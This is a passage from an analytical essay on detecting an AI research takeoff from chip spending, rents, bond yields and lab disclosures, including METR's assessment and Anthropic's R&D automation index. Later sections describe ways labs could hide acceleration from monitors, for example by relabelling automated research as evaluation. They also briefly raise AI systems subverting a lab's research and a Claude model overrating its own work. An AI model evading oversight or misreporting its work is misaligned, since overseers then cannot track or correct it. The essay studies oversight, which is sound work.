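A company's spending guidance depends on what its executives know. Microsoft's finance chief can see that a lab has ordered more capacity, but can't tell from an ordinary order why the lab wants it. If the lab only changes how it uses capacity it already rents, Microsoft may have no reason to revise its forecast. Alphabet's executives are better placed to know what a lab is doing because the company owns DeepMind.

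AI companies do sometimes share information about their internal work. On the July earnings call, according to StatementDog's *Google (GOOG) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), Alphabet told investors that it had started its most ambitious pre-training run yet, for Gemini 4. The Business Times reports that Google announced one of the Gemini 4 models in late October. Investors therefore learned about the run about three months before that model was announced. But Alphabet chose what to disclose and when, as did OpenAI in July, when it revealed a hundredfold increase in its coding agents' share of research compute after six months of growth.

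Executives might also hesitate to forecast higher spending, given how investors reacted in October. Meta's shares fell about 7 percent the day after it raised the lower end of its 2026 forecast to $135 billion. Alphabet's fell more than 10 percent after it reported spending more cash than it took in. NDTV Profit's *Microsoft's Surging Cloud Sales Show AI Spending Paying Off* reports that Microsoft's shares rose about 3 percent after it spent less than expected. Earnings and cash flow also affected these share prices, so the changes don't isolate the effect of spending plans. Still, a company that expected to need more chips might rent existing capacity or wait before announcing a larger budget.

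Without a leak or an announcement, prices can move early only if the takeoff changes something outsiders can already see, such as chip rents or the quality of a product. A lab that kept its best system private and ran it on chips it already had would change neither. If a credible leak reached investors, chip rents and share prices could rise the same day, even if the lab had ordered no extra chips.

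## Whether takeoff spending can be told from an investment boom

If spending jumped during a takeoff, outsiders would still have to work out why. Companies buy chips because of what they expect AI to earn, and those expectations can rise whether or not AI research has accelerated. The AI industry may already be in an investment boom driven by such expectations.

### How expectations alone can raise spending

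Beaudry and Portier, in *Stock Prices, News, and Economic Fluctuations*, compared stock prices with productivity and concluded that business cycles look largely like responses to news about future technology. Stock prices react first. Investment, consumption and working hours then boom, a few years before productivity rises.

Expectations can also rise without good reason. In *Expectation-Driven Boom-Bust Cycles*, Brianti and Cormun (2024) found, using surveys of professional forecasters, that technology and other known economic causes do not explain much of the forecasters' growth expectations.

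A change in expected demand can cause a proportionally much larger change in spending. For example, a cloud company might own $100 billion of chips and spend $20 billion a year replacing a fifth of them. If its executives come to expect 2.7 times as much demand, they will want $270 billion of chips within a year. That year they have to spend $170 billion on extra chips and $20 billion on replacements, or $190 billion in total, which is more than nine times what they spent before. If their forecast then stays the same, they spend only $54 billion on replacements the next year, a fall of over 70 percent.

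Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, work backward from capital spending to the productivity gain that would justify it. They estimate that spending at Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle will grow from $155 billion in 2022 to $1,090 billion in 2027. To justify that growth, the AI sector would have to become about 2.7 times as productive. Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming* points out that the calculation assumes these companies' expectations are accurate. The result is therefore better evidence of what executives believe than of what AI research has achieved.

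Companies may also spend because they fear falling behind. Suppose a company sees a one-in-five chance of enormous demand for AI, in which case a shortage of chips would cost it $400 billion. The expected cost of going without extra chips is $80 billion, so spending $50 billion on them makes sense, even though the company probably won't need them. If five companies reason this way, they spend an extra $250 billion without any change in AI. Each might also take its rivals' orders as a sign that the rivals know something, and order more.

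Suppliers can prolong a boom by financing their customers. A chipmaker might lend a cloud company money to buy the chipmaker's products. The sale is real, but it depends on the loan. Purchase commitments, which Chicago Booth (2026) describes as "quasi-credit", can have a similar effect. A customer's promise to buy raises the supplier's market value, which helps the supplier borrow and build more. If investors start to doubt the promise, the supplier's market value falls, which makes it harder to borrow and build.

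### The telecom boom of the late 1990s

All of this can happen even when the technology is growing fast. Telecom companies spent more than $444 billion on capital assets between 1996 and 2001, according to the Los Angeles Times (2002), and their debt peaked at $306 billion in 2000. Their average return on investment in 2001 was minus 82.8 percent.

Internet traffic was growing by about 100 percent a year, according to an account published by the Richmond Fed, but industry officials had claimed it was doubling every 90 days. Over two years, the claimed rate would multiply traffic by about 280 and the actual rate by four, so a network built for the claimed growth would have had about 70 times the capacity it needed.

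Carriers increased their long-distance fiber about fivefold between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001, according to the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko. Better equipment also let each fiber carry more data, which added to the excess capacity, as better software could add to a glut of AI chips. By April 2001, customers were using less than 3 percent of the long-distance backbone, down from 15 percent in 1988, according to the Dallas Fed.

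Even with hindsight, economists disagree about how much of the spending in the telecom boom was a mistake. *What investment patterns across equipment and industries tell us* attributes the 2000 surge in communications investment to overly optimistic profit expectations. But *Excessive(?) Entry of National Telecom Networks, 1990-2001* finds that the excess was in swaps and leases between carriers, not in physical construction. Counting shared routes separately for each carrier made the expansion look larger than it was. AI capex totals can similarly count some chips twice.

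### The AI boom so far

The AI boom is already larger than the telecom boom was. Wachter and Wachter estimate that telecom investment peaked at about 1.5 percent of American GDP, and they forecast that investment by the five AI companies will be 2.4 percent in 2026.

| Measure | Telecom | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Capital spending | $444 billion in 1996–2001 | $755 billion forecast for 2026 |
| Share of US GDP | about 1.5% at the peak | 2.4% forecast for 2026 |
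| Debt | $306 billion owed in 2000 | $218 billion of bonds issued in nine months of 2026 |
| Use of capacity | below 3% of the backbone in April 2001 | customers booking months ahead in spring 2026 |

These comparisons are rough. The dollar figures aren't adjusted for inflation, and the AI figures include the companies' spending outside the United States. The telecom debt figure covers everything the industry owed, while the AI debt figure covers only new bonds from five companies. The figure for unused telecom capacity dates from after the boom ended, so we can't conclude that AI capacity will stay in demand.

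Revenue is the main evidence that customers want all this computing power. Google Cloud's revenue more than doubled in a year to $30.71 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Business Times. Anthropic's quarterly revenue more than tripled from the first quarter to the third. Jessica Wachter argued in a Barron's article, republished by Mint (2026), that the growth of OpenAI and Anthropic proves people will pay for AI. She thinks the data centers already under construction carry little more than the ordinary risk of investing in shares.

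Companies are nevertheless spending faster than they earn. Alphabet's free cash flow was minus $5.9 billion in the second quarter of 2026, its first negative figure in 22 years as a public company, and minus $9.07 billion in the third. LaC News24 reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of the year. Barron's puts their capital spending at $330 billion for the first half and an estimated $469 billion for the second. If half of the second-half spending fell in the third quarter, the bonds equalled almost two-fifths of capital spending over the nine months. Goldman Sachs expects the five companies' debt to grow by another $400 billion in 2027, according to LaC News24.

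Supplier financing is harder to measure. Alphabet's $98.5 billion of backstops and guarantees can serve a similar purpose. Customers sometimes finance the supplier instead. Some Oracle customers pay for their capacity in advance or bring their own chips, and Wachter and Wachter note that Oracle's reported capex excludes these arrangements.

S&P Global's *The Price of Intelligence* concludes that AI investment has become extreme, but that its financing is not yet as fragile as the dot-com boom's. Capital spending is higher relative to depreciation, the cost of assets wearing out, than at earlier peaks. But S&P 500 companies entered the boom with far more cash. In 2021, they held 3.3 times their annual capital spending, three times the ratio at the dot-com peak, and they have been running this down since.

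S&P Global divides investment cycles into four phases:

- **Build:** companies invest more because they expect higher returns.
- **Stretch:** they keep investing even as interest rates rise.
- **Overshoot:** new investments no longer earn more than their financing costs.
- **Digest:** investment falls.

The main danger, in its view, is that companies will switch from cash to debt before returns justify the spending. BIS's *Financing the AI boom* (2026) also expects more borrowing, especially from private lenders, though in January it considered the risks to financial stability moderate.

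Based on the financing evidence so far, the spending looks more like an ordinary boom with unusually rich investors than a repeat of the telecom crash. This evidence suggests how easily the spending could collapse, but it doesn't show whether AI research is accelerating.

### Forecasts that nearly tripled

Recent forecasts of capital spending have been far too unstable for an outsider to detect a takeoff by looking for spending that exceeds them by an unusual amount. Barron's examined more than a decade of analysts' estimates and found that by August 2026, analysts had raised their forecasts of 2027 capital spending by an average of 183 percent across the five companies, compared with an average revision of 33 percent over the previous decade.

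| Company | Increase in forecast 2027 capital spending |
|---|---|
| Alphabet | 266% |
| Oracle | 262% |
| Meta | 162% |
| Amazon | 147% |
| Microsoft | 78% |

Alphabet's forecast rose from $82 billion to $301 billion. If it had risen by the usual 33 percent, it would have reached about $109 billion. An outsider who treated a doubling of forecast spending as a sign of takeoff would already have seen that sign at four of the five companies, but the best available estimate is that the software loop is still too weak to sustain itself.

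Using the latest forecast instead of the first would bring the baseline closer to actual spending. But analysts raise their estimates when companies announce bigger plans, so if a takeoff caused those plans, the baseline would already include its effect. The latest forecasts may also be wrong for reasons unrelated to a takeoff. Barron's cites Goldman Sachs strategists who called the consensus for 2027 "likely too conservative".

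### Revenue, utilization, old chips and debt

Without a reliable forecast, an outsider could check other evidence that might distinguish a takeoff from a boom.

One year's revenue can be far below one year's spending even when the investment is sound, because new chips earn money over several years. If $755 billion of assets last six years and investors want a 10 percent annual return, the assets need to earn about $173 billion a year after operating costs. Still, if spending rises much faster than revenue, companies may be relying on hope.

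High revenue can also mislead. Start-ups may pay for AI with investors' money, so some of the revenue that seems to justify the boom may come from the boom. Rising revenue doesn't rule out overbuilding either. Odlyzko notes that total revenue from telecom services was still growing when the equipment suppliers crashed. A lab that keeps its best AI for its own research could also be in a takeoff without earning anything extra from customers.

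Idle chips would suggest that companies had built too much, but telecom's experience shows that utilization can be easy to misread. Lightwave's *Is too much fiber not enough?* describes how people confused average bandwidth use with the share of fiber in service and the number of empty slots in equipment. Applying the 3 percent figure everywhere could badly understate how full an established carrier's network was.

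Utilization figures for AI chips could also be misleading. A chip might be switched on but waiting for data, or busy with work that nobody values much. Full utilization would look the same whether the chips served paying customers or ran automated researchers. Utilization can help identify overbuilding, but it can't distinguish a takeoff from a boom with plenty of customers.

**Prices of old chips.** These prices don't reliably distinguish a takeoff from a boom. Better software should make old chips more valuable, and a glut at the end of a boom should make them lose value quickly. But a boom can also raise their prices while supply is short, if well-funded start-ups compete for every available chip, and a takeoff could lower them if it needed newer chips. Rents for old chips rose in 2026, which could fit either explanation.

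Heavy borrowing could indicate either speculation or a takeoff, because a company that knew a takeoff had begun might borrow to buy chips before the extra revenue arrived. Companies can also fund an investment boom with cash, as they have for much of the current one.

Outsiders can't see all the borrowing that pays for data centers. Columbia Business School describes data centers that companies finance through leases and separate legal entities, including a project linked to Meta that cost roughly $27 billion. It warns that such deals make the risk harder to see.

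The interest rate on company debt gives some information about how lenders view the risk. MSCI's *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026) reports that many hyperscalers now pay a larger premium over government bonds than they did before AI borrowing accelerated in late 2025. But lenders care mainly about default. They receive the same fixed payment whether an AI company does moderately or spectacularly well, so they have little reason to distinguish a takeoff from ordinary success.

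### Real interest rates

Government bond prices might show what investors expect without depending on any single company. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue that real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates should rise if investors expect transformative AI soon. People who expect to be much richer want to borrow and spend now, and people who expect AI to kill everyone have little reason to save. In either case, it takes higher rates to attract savings.

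A standard formula combines these effects:

```
r = ρ + θ·g + x − ½·θ²·σ²
```

Here, r is the real interest rate, and ρ is people's preference for spending now. The term g is expected growth in consumption, and θ measures how much people dislike uneven consumption. The yearly chance of extinction is x, and σ is uncertainty about growth. If ρ is 1 percent, θ is 1, and x and σ are zero, growth of 2 percent gives an interest rate of 3 percent, and growth of 7 percent gives 8 percent.

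In their original post, Chow and colleagues noted that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was a long way off or markets were badly underestimating it.

Several economists have since questioned whether rates would rise at all. One reason is that people save more when the future is uncertain, which the last term in the formula captures. In Wachter and Wachter's model, expected long-run growth reaches about 7 percent a year, but the rate on safe bonds rises by only about half a percentage point. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can take different forms. For example, people who expected AI to produce valuable new medicines might save to buy them later, which would lower rates.

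The economist Caleb Maresca has reached opposite results on interest rates in two papers. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) assumes that wealthier households will control more AI labor, so households compete to build up wealth before AI arrives, and interest rates rise substantially. In the other paper, according to Blockworks, the rate on safe assets falls almost to zero while economic growth rises from 2 to 11 percent.

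The best market evidence so far also goes against the simple prediction. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) examined American bond yields around 30 major model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields on some long-term bonds fell by more than 0.1 percentage points and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner.

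In a simple version of the formula, these falls mean that the average release lowered expected annual growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or the yearly probability of an extreme outcome by about 0.1. For this to be right, investors would have to see faster AI progress as bad for growth, or as making disaster or extreme abundance less likely. Andrews and Farboodi therefore consider other explanations, including that the gains from AI go to wealthy households that save much of them.

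Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, suggest that AI makes government debt safer because faster growth raises tax revenue much more than it raises public spending. They calculate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year would raise the value of American government debt by $1.3 trillion. If markets fully accounted for this gain, yields would fall by about 0.7 percentage points, though the article also gives a figure of 1.0. Good news about AI could then lower yields even if investors expected faster growth.

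The type of model released also seems to matter. Andrews and Farboodi report that *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of models whose weights anyone could download.

Yields have also risen for reasons that have little to do with expected AI progress. Kitco's *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market* (2026) attributes part of that year's increase to the wave of bond issues. In *AI Financing Needs Do Not Override Cyclical Drivers of Yield*, Karoui, of the investment firm PIMCO, attributes higher yields mainly to changing expectations of central bank policy. Axios' *Big Tech's borrowing binge gives Treasury bonds competition* (2026) also cites inflation and government debt as causes.

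Real interest rates are a poor way to distinguish a takeoff from a boom, because a boom can raise them through borrowing alone and investors who foresee a takeoff might push them up or down. Andrews and Farboodi also needed 30 releases to find a pattern, while someone trying to detect a takeoff would have only one.

### How far a surge should move an outsider

We can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much a surge in spending should change an outsider's estimate of the chance that a takeoff is under way. Suppose the outsider starts at 10 percent, and the chance of a surge is 80 percent with a takeoff and 60 percent without one. These numbers are illustrative, but the 60 percent reflects how often an investment boom could produce the same surge.

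```
P(takeoff | surge) = (0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9)
                   = 0.08 / 0.62
                   ≈ 13%
```

In 1,000 such situations, 100 would involve a takeoff, and spending would surge in 80 of them. It would also surge in 540 of the 900 without a takeoff. So 80 of the 620 surges an outsider saw would occur during a takeoff.

The estimate depends mainly on how often surges happen without a takeoff:

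| Chance of a surge without a takeoff | Estimate after seeing a surge |
|---|---|
| 60% | 13% |
| 30% | 23% |
| 10% | 47% |
| 5% | 64% |

A year without a surge in spending would lower the estimated probability of a takeoff from the original 10 percent to about 5 percent. This would be slightly reassuring, but it would not rule out a takeoff on chips that labs already had.

Spending, cloud revenue, chip rents and borrowing are all weak signals, and combining them may help little. One wave of optimism can raise all of them, so after the first signal, the others may add almost nothing. If they were independent, five signals as informative as the surge would raise the estimate from 10 to about 32 percent.

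Investors can also move prices because they misread AI news, as they did when Nvidia's shares fell sharply in January 2025. A signal, however dramatic, is useful only if it rarely appears when no takeoff is under way.

### How a boom could bring about a takeoff

The calculation treats a surge in spending only as a sign of a takeoff, though a surge could also help cause one. In the money loops that Cunningham and colleagues describe, revenue pays for more compute, but in a boom investors can provide the money before the revenue exists. Even if investors are wrong about how much customers will pay, labs can still use the chips bought with that money to train larger models and run more experiments.

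A lab's AI might be slightly too weak to sustain the software loop when enthusiastic investors pay for three times as much compute. The lab uses it to train a model that does much better research. If that model makes the loop strong enough, progress can keep accelerating on the chips the lab now has. So even an outsider who correctly attributes the spending to an investment boom can't conclude that no takeoff will follow.

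An investment boom matters most if automated research needs more chips for experiments. A lab without access to the boom's money might then stall, while a better-funded one would keep going. If small experiments are enough, the boom would make less difference.

A takeoff could begin after the boom had ended. John Turner, a financial historian whom Barron's interviewed, calls some manias "useful bubbles" because investors lose money but society keeps the railways or networks they paid for. Unsold AI capacity could likewise become cheap, and a lab might then rent enough for a large research effort while new orders were falling. Chips age faster than railways, so this opportunity would be shorter.

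Someone estimating the chance of a future takeoff should therefore treat a spending surge differently from someone asking whether a takeoff has already begun. If the extra compute raised the chance of a takeoff over the next two years from 10 to 15 percent, that increase would matter more than the three-point increase in the Bayesian example. But the chip orders would have come before any such takeoff, so the increase would be a reason to watch what labs do with the chips.

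## Which takeoff scenarios spending would reveal and which it would miss

How much outsiders could learn from spending depends mainly on how long a takeoff lasts and how soon the lab runs out of chips. The table applies the evidence on rents, contracts and company accounts to six cases. Nobody has observed a takeoff, so every entry about one is an inference. Times are measured from when research starts to accelerate or, in a boom, from when expectations rise.

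| Case | Rental prices | Purchase commitments | Guidance | Reported capital spending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeoff over several years, with growing revenue | Rise first, within weeks or months | Rise next, at each quarterly report | Rises several times | Rises after 4–10 months and keeps rising | Detection, but easy to mistake for a boom |
| Research short of experimental compute | Rise within weeks, once the lab has no chips to spare | Rise in 1–4 months, or before the takeoff if the lab foresees the shortage | Rises with commitments | Rises after 4–10 months | Detection while the lab is still waiting for chips |
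| Fast software-only takeoff in one lab that reallocates its chips | Little change, unless the lab rents replacements | On plan | On plan | On plan for six months or more | Miss, or late detection if the takeoff lasts |
| Acceleration confined to AI research | Little change | On plan, unless investors learn of it | On plan | On plan | Miss |
| Secret or government-directed takeoff | May jump within days if a government takes chips off the market | Hidden in totals, or unpublished | On plan | On plan, or late and unexplained | Miss, or late detection without a known cause |
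| Investment boom with no takeoff | Rise while chips are scarce | Rise in 1–4 months | Rises early, sometimes before use of AI changes | Rises after 4–10 months | False alarm |

### Slow takeoffs and shortages of experimental compute

Outsiders would see about ten sets of quarterly results during a 30-month takeoff. Rents, purchase commitments and capital spending would rise in turn, repeatedly, while AI kept improving, so outsiders who missed the early signs could notice later ones.

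The cause of a spending surge would be harder to identify. In the Bayesian example, one surge raised the estimated chance of a takeoff from 10 to 13 percent. Ten independent surges of the same kind would raise it to about 66 percent. But a single wave of optimism can last for years, as it did in telecoms, so ten quarters of rising spending would be much weaker evidence than ten independent surges.

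Chip rents might help distinguish a slow takeoff from a boom. In a boom, rents should fall once supply catches up with demand, whereas in a takeoff each new generation of AI could make the chips able to run it more valuable again. An outsider would need a year or two of data to see the difference, and a slow takeoff would last long enough to provide it.

If a shortage of compute for experiments holds research back, delays in spending data matter less, because the takeoff can't speed up until the lab gets more chips. Once the lab had no chips to spare, it would order more and rent whatever it could find, pushing up rental prices. Cloud companies could disclose those commitments before the chips arrived and research sped up again.

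Spending could still fail to reveal a takeoff if the lab waited for chips it had already ordered. Its spending would stay on plan, but a takeoff that kept pace with those deliveries would be much slower than the ones that worry people most.

### Takeoffs on chips a lab already has

A takeoff of six months or less would probably not show up in spending data, because a lab can switch its own chips to running automated researchers without signing a new contract. In a longer takeoff, the earliest public sign would probably be a rise in the spot price of renting chips, once the lab had used up the chips it could spare.

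If the gains stayed inside AI research, more time would not do much to help outsiders detect the explosion from spending, because customers would not pay for extra chips. The lab could raise the money from investors, but it would have to give them a reason, and the public might learn of that reason before it learned of any chip orders.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a narrow acceleration might solve long-standing mathematical puzzles and advance computational chemistry. If the lab published them, a run of such results might be a better sign of it than anything in a cloud company's accounts.

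### Secret programs and ordinary booms

A government directing a takeoff could take chips from a cloud company or buy its own. Suppose it ordered a cloud company to hand over 100,000 chips that other customers were renting. Those customers would bid for replacements and spot rental prices would jump within days, but capital spending would not change because nobody would have ordered new chips. If the government built its own data center, the chipmaker's sales would rise, but the purchase would not appear in any cloud company's capital spending. Outsiders would see the shortage or the large sale, but officials could forbid the companies to explain it.

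A private lab could keep a takeoff secret just by saying nothing, because evidence about automated AI research comes almost entirely from what companies choose to release. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, concludes that extreme scenarios may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance.

An investment boom produces nearly the same sequence as a slow takeoff, except that guidance and share prices can rise before anyone uses AI differently. Forecast spending had already doubled by August 2026, which would have set off an alarm for any outsider using that threshold. A higher threshold would prevent some false alarms but also make a slow takeoff easier to miss.

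Whether that alarm was entirely false is less clear than it was in August.

### Anthropic's doubled pace

On 5 November 2026, METR published an assessment based on 11 weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

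Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration in Anthropic's progress, a figure METR considers very uncertain. If the estimate is right, Anthropic would have progressed at only about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's contribution.

These findings don't establish that a software intelligence explosion has begun. Anthropic's compute kept growing, so we can't tell whether its research would have accelerated without more chips. METR also warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow.

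Still, this is the closest thing so far to a test of what outsiders can infer from spending. Anthropic spent almost four times as much on compute in the first half of 2026 as a year earlier, and chip rents rose. Someone with these figures could have suspected a change but not measured it. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd wrote in May that compute prices might be rising as one would expect if algorithms were improving quickly. But he attributed the acceleration in revenue to Anthropic and thought it might not last. He also doubted that AI had made researchers productive enough to cause a large acceleration.

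Anthropic's public models gave incomplete evidence of the acceleration. Its technical report on one of them, Haiku 5.5, put the acceleration at 1.7, and METR attributes its higher figure to newer, unreleased models. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that someone looking only at public models could still have argued that, apart from one jump, the pace had not changed.

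### What reports on compute use would add

Outsiders could detect more takeoffs if they knew what labs used their chips for. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that measuring this requires evidence from inside the companies.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 measures of how far AI has taken over AI research, how fast AI is progressing and how well people can still oversee the work. They include benchmark tests, staff surveys and counts of incidents in which AI systems tried to subvert a lab's research. Two of the measures concern the use of money and chips:

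- The distribution of compute is the amount that goes to training, experiments, evaluation, internal inference and customers. If AI is taking over research, internal inference should grow relative to inference for customers.
- The capital share is the percentage of research spending that goes on compute. It should rise as AI takes over work that people used to do.

In the million-chip example, the shift would show up in how compute is distributed. The number of chips running automated researchers would rise from 0.75 percent to 75 percent of the number serving customers. The capital share would stay the same, because the chips were already part of the research budget.

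The distribution of compute would also not reveal faster research at a lab that kept the same split while better software let each chip do more research. To detect this, outsiders would need another of the 14 measures, the yearly fall in the compute needed for a fixed level of performance. This is close to the rate of efficiency progress that Tadepalli found most useful for judging whether an explosion is possible.

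Chan and colleagues think labs could collect both spending measures fairly easily, since they already track compute closely and account for research costs. Publishing them is harder because the distribution of compute would reveal a lab's resources and research productivity to its rivals. Labs could instead share it confidentially with governments, perhaps combined into industry totals.

An industry-wide figure could hide which lab had changed. Suppose five labs of equal size each use 0.3 percent of their chips for automated researchers, and one of them raises its share to 30 percent. The industry figure rises to about 6 percent. Officials would notice the 20-fold increase, but they couldn't distinguish it from the much less alarming case in which all five labs had moved to 6 percent.

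Many of the measures would also lag behind events, and a small change in them could matter a great deal. If AI did nearly all of a lab's research while people still chose its direction, automating that last task could speed up progress dramatically but barely change the published figures.

### The share nobody publishes

Cunningham and colleagues want data for a more specific purpose, which is to calculate the strength of the software loop. Their most important requests are for:

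- the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency;
- the split of research spending among people, data, experiments and inference;
- direct evidence of AI's contribution, such as the share of technical advances it produced.

The split matters because it indicates how much each input contributes. A lab that minimizes its costs will spend on each input until another dollar would help equally anywhere. An input's share of spending then equals the percentage gain in research effort from 1 percent more of that input. This gives two formulas:

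```
Growth of research effort  =  sum of (share of spending × growth of that input)

Strength of the loop       =  (growth of efficiency / growth of research effort)
                              × (γ × inference share of spending) × 6.5
```

Here, γ (roughly 0.15 to 0.3) is the value of a better model relative to more copies of the same one, and 6.5 is the elasticity of capability with respect to algorithmic efficiency, based on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The loop sustains itself if its strength exceeds 1.

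Outsiders have rough estimates for some of the inputs, such as the number of staff at frontier labs, which has been growing two- to threefold a year. But Cunningham and colleagues write "No data available" for the share spent on inference.

To see how much this gap matters, suppose algorithmic efficiency triples in a year, inference for research grows 100-fold, and every other input triples. The last two columns use γ = 0.3.

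| Inference share of research spending | Growth of research effort | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.6-fold | 0.08 |
| 20% | 6-fold | 0.24 |

Both results are far below 1, but changing one unpublished share almost triples the estimate. The calculation based on engineers' self-reported productivity gave about 0.6, so that share could also help explain why the two methods disagree.

Cunningham and colleagues also ask for staff numbers by seniority and role, the training compute of models released since 2024, and total yearly research spending. Each lab would have to supply its own price index with the total, because compute prices fall quickly while wages do not.

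However, spending shares depend on the lab's judgment. If managers overestimate what their AI agents can do, a high inference share will reflect that error.

### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

On 17 September 2026, Anthropic published a direct measure of how much of its research AI was doing. It uses a scale from Epoch AI, which Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes as running from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

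Anthropic examined Slack messages and other internal records to classify its AI research and development. Claude led 26 percent of the work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. A Claude model might rate Claude's work too generously, or misread a conversation in which nobody recorded who had the idea. About 64 percent of the work was rated AL3, so if a slightly more generous rater moved a tenth of it up a level, the share of work led by Claude would rise from 26 to 32 percent. An error of that size could not explain the whole increase since February. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work and the lack of a standard method.

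The index also can't measure how fast research is progressing. Claude might lead a quarter of the tasks, but if those were the easiest quarter, the effect on progress would be small.

Anthropic also reported that in one week of July, about 6 percent of the compute for AI research went to safety work. For AI-driven research, the share was about 12 percent.

These percentages put a rough limit on how much compute AI-driven research used. If the total includes AI-driven research, that research can't have used much more than half of the compute, because 12 percent of half is already 6 percent of the whole. If the rest of Anthropic's research devoted 5 percent of its compute to safety, AI-driven research used only about a seventh of the total. Its share may include experiments that agents ran as well as the agents' own inference, so it isn't quite the share that Cunningham and colleagues want.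 But Anthropic evidently can separate AI-driven research from the rest, so publishing the split should not take much more work.

### Objections to disclosure

Labs have a commercial reason to keep such figures secret, and they also give a safety reason. Anthropic redacted much of METR's November report. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that revealing exactly what drives the speedup could give other developers "a roadmap", which would speed up their progress and increase the risks METR worries about.

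This is a reasonable argument for hiding new methods, but it applies less well to compute shares. Rivals might infer from a high share that automated research is worth paying for, but OpenAI had already announced a 100-fold increase in its own. Secrecy also limits what the public can check. METR said Anthropic had removed most of the evidence it considered most useful, so the public had to rely on METR's judgment more than was ideal.

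Companies' assessments of themselves can also be wrong. In a May review, METR (2026) found that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small staff survey with coarse questions. In October, Anthropic employees who used its best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, while the company was progressing only about twice as fast as before.

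Labs could also distort the evidence deliberately. Chan and colleagues warn that labs might understate automation for fear of government intervention. A lab about to sell shares might exaggerate it. If regulators watched only internal inference, a lab could label its automated researchers' work as evaluation, or run those researchers through the service its customers use.

Common definitions would make this harder. Chan and colleagues suggest using software to classify each job on a lab's chips. Epoch AI has proposed a standard list of the tasks involved in AI research, but notes that someone would still have to measure how well AI does each one.

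An outside auditor could check the classifications against internal records if the lab grants access. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, although AI companies give it free use of their models. But METR worked at Anthropic by invitation. According to Globaia, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety before METR had reached a conclusion.

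Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic has promised to go further by embedding outside evaluators with access comparable to its own employees'. That would make it harder for the company to withhold one inconvenient set of figures, though the arrangement is still voluntary.

Cloud providers could supply an independent check, because they know how many chips each lab rents. That number alone would not show that a lab had moved chips from serving customers to automated research. A drop in the data leaving the provider's buildings might, because much of what automated researchers produce can stay inside, unlike answers to customers. This check would not work for Google, which owns its chips, and a government directing a takeoff could order providers not to report.

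Any of these reports would also have to come quickly. METR published its findings 85 days after its work at Anthropic began, and Anthropic's figures on safety compute appeared 59 days after the week they covered. In a takeoff where software doubled every 11 days, it would double almost eight times in 85 days and about five times in 59. To give outsiders time to act, a lab would have to report its internal inference every few weeks, or as soon as usage passed a level agreed in advance.
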